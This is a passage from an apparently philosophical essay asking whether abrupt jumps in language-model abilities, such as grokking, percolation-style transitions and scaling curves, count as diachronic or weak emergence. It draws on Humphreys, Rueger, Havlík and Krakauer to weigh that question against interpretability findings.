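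This experiment is weaker evidence than the addition runs. Replacing the top of a model leaves most of its learning in place, so the results show how reliably a damaged model recovers an ability rather than how often a fresh one acquires it. Models in the low cluster also scored below chance because they failed to give a valid answer, so the split is mainly about the answer format. The small models in Wei and colleagues' MMLU curves, by contrast, scored at chance. Format probably doesn't fully explain MMLU's flat stretch either, since Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading exam with a similar format, improved from the start.

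It is unclear how much random seeds matter in much larger models. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott compared runs of Pythia, a family of open models, with different seeds and found that runs of the larger models were more alike. If this trend continues, random variation between runs would explain fewer of the jumps that Wei and colleagues reported in models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

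### Grokking

A model's performance can also rise abruptly during a single training run. The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained a two-layer transformer on small sets of arithmetic-like problems. The network learned to solve all of its training problems but did no better than chance on problems it hadn't seen. Much later in training, its score on the unseen problems rose to nearly 100%.

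In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer that had grokked modular addition computes its answers. (In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2.) The network treats the numbers as rotations around a circle. The circuit that does this grew gradually while the test score stayed flat. The score rose suddenly only later, as the network shed the weights it had used to memorise the training problems.

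Language models see most of their training text only once, so it isn't obvious that they can grok. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for the effect in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training passage as memorised once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. They grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, and paired each group with similar training passages. In the pairs they plotted, accuracy jumped well after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for passages memorised later.

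The grouping of questions may produce part of this leap. If a group consists of questions that the model starts answering correctly at a certain checkpoint and never gets wrong again, the group's accuracy has to rise at that checkpoint, even if the model is improving gradually overall.

Li and colleagues also looked inside the model. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. While the model was memorising a set of passages, the passages' routes through the experts diverged. Afterwards, the routes gradually became more alike, except in the final layer, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated with benchmark accuracy at above 0.92 in absolute value. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correlations rest on fewer than ten checkpoints, and any two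 quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate. Still, the pattern resembles the one in modular addition, in that the scores jumped while the model's internals changed gradually.

### When the loss drops too

Lubana and colleagues found more abrupt changes in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024). They invented a language with a grammar and rules about which words go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small transformer on new sentences throughout, so it couldn't memorise them by repetition. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it went from almost never matching subjects, verbs and objects correctly to doing so perfectly, and the loss dropped sharply at the same point. Soon afterwards, it improved suddenly at narrower tasks, such as putting scrambled sentences in order.

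Lubana and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent only if several tasks improve nonlinearly together, at the point where the model learns a structure that the ability requires. A steep curve alone does not meet this definition, and an experimenter can check whether an ability does.

In a later stage, the model began to infer which descriptions suit which things, even for pairs it had never seen together. Lubana and colleagues explain the timing with percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered links join into a large network. In this network, each thing and each property is a dot, and a line joins two dots if they occur together in the training data. If "man" and "lawyer" share some properties, the model can infer that other properties of one also apply to the other. With E things and K properties, the dots form only small connected groups until there are about $\sqrt{EK}$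 lines, and then one large group begins to grow. A class in the invented language has 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the large group begins to grow once about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs are linked.

According to this theory, quadrupling the number of properties should double the delay before the change. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, $K$, the model's choice of descriptions followed that rule. But the delay before the model could unscramble descriptive sentences grew roughly as $K^{1.5}$, which they could not explain.

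Most of their measurements concern the model's output, but they also saw the attention heads reorganise rapidly as the model learned the grammar, which is some evidence of a sudden internal change at that stage. The percolation theory predicts a milder change, in which the large island grows continuously from nothing and produces a bend like the one in Du and colleagues' curves.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250, several statistics of its output shifted together, while the loss curve stayed smooth. The variety of non-words peaked and then collapsed, and the average length of correct words began to rise from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. Hong and Hong argue that their measures are continuous, so the objection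 about metrics does not apply to them.

This isn't convincing, because a string counts as a correct word only if every letter is right. At the default setting, the model also always wrote the most probable next character, so a tiny change in probability could change which character it wrote. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies to both thresholds. Hong and Hong did not measure the network's internal workings, so their results don't show whether anything there changed suddenly.

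Trott and a co-author tested when Pythia models learn to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and compared this with changes inside the models. All the models began to improve rather sharply at around training step 1,000. At the same time, some attention heads in the smallest model began to link the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. Disabling the heads that seemed responsible made the models worse at the task, but had no effect at checkpoints from before they had learned it. Here the internal change seems to have been about as sudden as the change in behaviour, and to have helped cause it. The models, especially the larger ones, kept part of the ability without these heads, so other components must contribute too.

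### Loss by the calendar

These studies measure progress by model size, data, loss or training steps, but people who worry about sudden abilities usually want to know when those abilities will appear. A record of how the best models' loss has fallen from year to year might seem to provide that date.

Even if an ability depended smoothly on loss, a forecaster could not tell from such a record when it will arrive. She would need to know both what loss the ability requires and when models will reach it. She might know the required loss exactly and estimate from the past trend that models will need seven more years, but if loss then began to fall seven times faster, they would need only one. If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, she may not know the required loss either, because every model short of the threshold scores at chance, and those scores don't show where the threshold lies.

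Such a record also wouldn't be enough to test the thresholds. Losses on different texts aren't directly comparable, and a test would need benchmark scores from models on both sides of a threshold.

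## Are these jumps emergence in the philosophers' sense?

Suppose some of the jumps are real and remain under any reasonable change of metric. Whether they are diachronic emergence depends first on which things we compare. Each point on Wei and colleagues' curves is a separate model, and the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters was not made from the one with 13 billion. Humphreys requires whatever emerges to result from a transformation of something earlier, so a jump between models is not emergence in his sense, however sharp it is. His account can at least apply to training, because training is a process in one system.

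Humphreys and Rueger did not develop their accounts with language model scaling in mind. Applying those accounts to scaling extends their views, and they might not accept the results.

### Turning a knob or building a bigger machine

A looser definition might let a series of models qualify. According to *As Below, So Before* (2019), a paper on the emergence of spacetime, diachronic emergence compares descriptions of a system at different times "or otherwise under different conditions". Model size could be such a condition. But the same passage assumes that one system has undergone a change, and two models of different sizes are separate systems.

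Rueger's account is more promising, because *Physical emergence, diachronic and synchronic* defines novelty by how a dynamical system responds when one of its parameters changes. Training is a dynamical system because a fixed rule updates the weights step by step. One could hold the rule, the architecture and the training text constant, vary the number of weights, and ask whether the outcome of training changes in type at some critical size.

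The fit is imperfect. Speeding up one of the cylinders in the vortex experiment changes how the same fluid behaves, whereas going from 13 to 175 billion weights is more like replacing the apparatus with a larger one. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell raise the related problem that the control parameter in a physical phase transition is typically a single quantity, such as temperature, while "scale" stands for billions of interdependent weights, a huge body of human text, or both.

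Even setting this aside, a steep curve isn't enough, because a cutoff can make gradual improvement look steep. A better candidate is the cluster of successful runs that appeared in Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments once the models had three layers. A new type of outcome became possible at a critical size, much as vortices become possible at a critical speed. The later, gradual rise in the share of successful runs would not count. Even the new cluster would be emergent only in Rueger's weak sense, in which emergent properties are always structural, meaning that they are either defined by lower-level properties and the relations between them or realised in properties defined that way.

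### Does training transform the network?

Humphreys' test for novelty depends on a starting domain and an operation. Here are three ways to apply it to an ability that appears during training:

| Starting domain | Operation | Is the ability novel? |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scores, or scores of smaller models | Extending the curve | Yes, if the curve is flat before the jump |
| Measurements inside the network early in training | Applying a fitted formula | Its timing is not, in a few tested cases |
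| Starting weights, data and update rule | Running the whole training process | No |

The middle row comes from *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), which fitted a formula to five Pythia models and then predicted when a capability would appear in six others. All six predictions fell within 25% of the observed time, with a median error of 5%. A second version used only a single attention score at step 512, after 0.36% of training, when none of the models yet showed the capability. Its median error was about 13%. Scores from 200 random attention heads predicted no better than guessing, so the choice of head mattered. Five of the six test models were Pythia variants trained on deduplicated data, so this is not yet strong evidence about other families. But it shows that an ability can be novel relative to the score curve and, at the same moment, predictable from measurements inside the network.

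Trained networks also meet Humphreys' other positive criteria fairly well. They show holism, because no single unit can translate a sentence, and some autonomy. In Trott's tests, for example, the Pythia models kept part of an ability after losing the attention heads that seemed responsible for it.

The harder condition is the failure of generative atomism. If one describes the parts of a network by the jobs they do, training transforms them much as a mob transforms its members. An attention head that did nothing useful becomes one that links "lamb" to "marinated". But Humphreys stopped short of calling the mob ontologically emergent, since neuroscience might one day explain it with unchanging parts. For a neural network, the equivalent theory already exists, because people wrote it. In the simplest form of training, each update is

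$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \epsilon\,\nabla L_t(w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the list of weights at step t, $L_t$ is the loss on the current batch of text, and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla L_t$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update moves the weights the opposite way. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed function, both before and after the ability appears. Only the values of the weights change, and the formula accounts for each change.

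So abilities that appear in training are not ontologically emergent by the standard Humphreys applies to mobs. They also fail Guay and Sartenaer's condition that new laws must govern the later state, since the same update rule applies throughout training. Resisting this conclusion by treating a unit's weights as part of its essence would make every training step a transformation into a different kind of unit, including the thousands of steps during which no new ability appears.

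These jumps could more easily count as emergent under Yates' relative notion of emergence. An ability could be emergent relative to a theory of what the attention heads do, but reducible relative to the arithmetic of the weights. This seems a sensible way to describe the lamb example, though it makes emergence depend on the chosen theory.

### The trained network and its copy

Weak emergence requires only that nobody can derive the later state without simulating the process. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, suggests tentatively that training meets this condition, because the only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation", since training carries out the process rather than imitating it. One reason to agree is that training is extremely sensitive to its starting weights. Havlík quotes a finding by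 Summers and Dinneen (2021) that changing one starting weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have the same effect as replacing them all with new random values. A shortcut that only approximated training would soon diverge from the actual weights.

An ability may be predictable without working out the model's exact weights, because many different sets of weights can support the same skill. Similarly, we can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking each molecule. The Pythia predictions are a shortcut of this kind for the timing of one capability. Whether an ability is weakly emergent may therefore depend on how precisely one wants to describe it.

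In *Synchronic and Diachronic Emergence*, Humphreys made weak emergence depend on history, so a bow-tie pattern counts as emergent if it evolves through an automaton's steps but not if it is stamped. Copying a newly trained network's weights to a second machine produces a network that gives the same answers to every question, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. But copying skips the training just as the stamp skips the automaton's steps, so the copy's abilities should not count as emergent. This is awkward because nearly everyone who uses a language model uses a copy.

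One could reply that the copy inherits its history from the original. But then the stamp would also inherit the bow-tie's history if someone carved it by tracing the evolved bow-tie. The only network that clearly lacked the right history would be one whose weights came from a random number generator and matched the trained ones by an extremely unlikely coincidence.

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, leave less room for history. They assume that a system's future depends only on its present state, so a person's past, for example, matters only through the memories and other traces it has left. In their simplest type of emergence, a large-scale theory emerges from a small-scale one if letting the small-scale state evolve and then summarising it gives the same result as summarising it first and letting the summary evolve by its own rule. Whether a network meets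 this condition depends on its weights and not on how it got them, so the condition holds for both the original and the copy or for neither.

This doesn't refute Humphreys, since two identical things can have different origins, as a real banknote and a perfect forgery do. But it limits what we can learn about an ability from knowing that it is emergent in his sense, because the copied network is exactly as capable, and as dangerous, as the trained one. Bedau's definition can also be read in a way that classifies both networks the same. If the small-scale facts are the finished weights rather than the starting ones, the test is whether anyone can derive the network's answers without running it, and the result is the same for both. Sartenaer's view that emergence always has a synchronic and a diachronic side fits this case well.

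### From pixels to edges to objects

In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks* (2017), Humphreys discussed the passage of an image through the layers of a trained network, not training or scaling. He treated this process as a possible case of diachronic conceptual emergence, the kind that calls for new concepts. Each layer builds its own representation from the previous layer's, and one can regard each representation as autonomous.

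At first, nobody could read these representations. Humphreys compared them to the raw data of a CT scanner, which look like meaningless bands until a mathematical transformation turns them into a picture of the body. Researchers then found a way to map each layer's activity back to pixels, and saw that the first layer represents edges, the next combinations of edges, and so on up to whole objects. Humphreys thought this building up of complex representations from simpler ones undermined the original impression of emergence.

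He was cautious about the example because the readable pictures might be a product of the mapping. Covering part of an object could also make a network fail suddenly, which suggests that its representations don't combine as reliably as words do. He added that a failure to combine reliably would not be enough for emergence.

Humphreys counts it as a strength of diachronic accounts that they explain how emergence happens, yet in this argument the explanation weakens the case for emergence. Someone who wants to understand the network still needs the concept of an edge, even after learning how the first layer computes edges from pixels. That seems to be enough for conceptual emergence by Humphreys's own definition. The explanation does remove the mystery, and with it any suggestion of inferential emergence.

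### Are all abilities emergent, or hardly any?

Havlík thinks the debate about jumps has focused on the wrong thing. He objects that Wei and colleagues' definition describes only the outward signs of emergence. If developers had only ever built large models, which acquired every ability easily, nobody could define an emergent ability by its absence in smaller models, but the abilities would still have arisen from the same internal processes.

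His own criterion is that nobody can derive what a network does from the behaviour of its individual neurons. Each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but the ability to recognise a cat is spread across the whole network. Nor does knowing that a network recognises cats reveal what any particular neuron does. By this criterion, abilities are emergent whether they arrive suddenly or gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly calls emergence the rule in deep learning and treats sudden improvement with scale as a separate, newer use of the word. In physics, McKenzie's *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2026) also defines emergence by properties that the parts lack, and notes that nobody has shown discontinuity or unpredictability to be necessary or sufficient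 for it.

Havlík is right that suddenness is the wrong test, but his own criterion is ambiguous. If "individual neurons" means neurons without their connections, the criterion is too easy to meet. Even a pocket calculator would meet it, since no single transistor can add and nobody could work out from one transistor that the calculator can. If the term includes the connections and weights, the claim that a network's abilities can't be deduced from them is sometimes false, because Nanda and colleagues worked out from a small network's weights how it did modular addition. Havlík would probably answer that large models are far more complex, and he maintains that no such deduction is possible even in principle. But his main support for this is the networks' complexity and sensitivity, along with disputed reductions elsewhere in science. Carroll and Parola warn that a property that seems impossible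 to derive may be one that nobody has derived yet.

Krakauer and his co-authors agree that emergence need not be abrupt, but they set a much higher standard. They require that the system reorganise in a way that permits a new, shorter description, from which one can predict its behaviour without the small-scale details. Engineers can predict how water flows from its pressure and bulk motion without tracking molecules. Such a description is called coarse-grained. They list five conditions and think that the word typically applies when at least some of them hold:

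- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation calls for a new description.
- Compression: the system uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds an internal "alphabet" in which it can encode regularities.
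- Generalisation: what the system acquires from one task helps it with different ones.

They also distinguish two sources of order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple parts with simple interactions produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of the way its many silicon and oxygen atoms bond, although nobody designed or selected the atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes in structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Training adjusts each of a model's weights individually to fit an enormous amount of human text, so it is much less clear that any of the resulting order arose without design or selection.

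For this reason they think that "learning" describes most of the reported abilities better than "emergence" does. They point out that a computer program may not work until someone writes its last loop, and that its performance then jumps without anything having emerged. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report a similar doubt. Researchers can often trace an ability to the training data, and it isn't very mysterious that a model can suggest chess moves after training on thousands of chess games.

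A learned ability can be emergent, however. Krakauer and his co-authors accept flocking and the brain's visual receptive fields as emergent, though evolution or learning produced them. They also argue that a system that took in every detail of its environment would not need a coarse-grained model. Language models seem unlikely to reach that limit, since Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models' capacity to memorise is bounded. A model that can't store all its training text has to represent it in some shorter way. It is still unclear whether that representation is a compact model of the subject or a large collection of unrelated tricks.

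*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) sets an even stricter standard, reserving the word "emergence" for global order that grows from local interactions. The system must apply one local rule repeatedly until it settles. Attention does not qualify because it relies on global coordination, so a transformer's grasp of grammar would not be emergent however it developed. This standard keeps the link with cellular automata, but it makes emergence depend on the network's wiring and not on what the network has learned.

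### Is it all in-context learning?

Sheng Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed another deflationary explanation. As Havlík quotes them, they concluded that the supposed emergent abilities result from a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Lu and colleagues thought that instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow instructions, probably works by making the model do something similar without examples.

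Havlík replies that a prompt can't be treated as an outside cause and subtracted from the model's performance, because a network does nothing without input. At the level of neurons, examples, instructions and questions are all patterns of activity, so nothing at that level distinguishes one part of the input as the source of the ability.

This doesn't answer Lu and colleagues, because their claim doesn't depend on telling inputs apart at the level of neurons. An experimenter can remove the examples from the prompt and see whether the ability disappears. Havlík makes a stronger point when he asks what they would count as truly emergent. As he understands them, they would require an improvement that came only from the model's internal states, without help from in-context learning. Evidence against them would then be an ability that large models show without examples or instruction tuning and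 that small models lack.

Their explanation may also raise the same question about in-context learning. If larger models are better at it, does that skill appear suddenly, and what changes inside the network when it does? A single skill that improved performance on many tasks at once would even resemble what Lubana and colleagues call emergence, if someone could identify the structure behind it.

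### What would count as evidence

Krakauer and his co-authors think evidence of emergence has to come from inside the network. They discuss a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seemed to form an internal representation of the board. This is closer to what they mean by emergence than any jump in scores, though it involved no scaling. They still consider the case unproven, because another study described the representation as a bag of heuristics and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the statistical pattern of an image-recognition network's weights changed in kind at the point where its error began to fall again after a temporary rise.

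Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network shows how much the two sides differ. "Rotation around a circle" is a short description of what thousands of separate weights do together, and it predicts the network's answers, including those to problems that weren't in its training data. This is good evidence of emergence by Krakauer and his co-authors' standard, but it should be evidence against emergence by Havlík's, because someone has derived the ability from the parts. Havlík doesn't accept that such mechanistic explanations explain emergence away, so it is hard to say what finding would change his mind. The circuit was already growing while the test score stayed flat, so anything that emerged in the network had begun to do so well before the jump.
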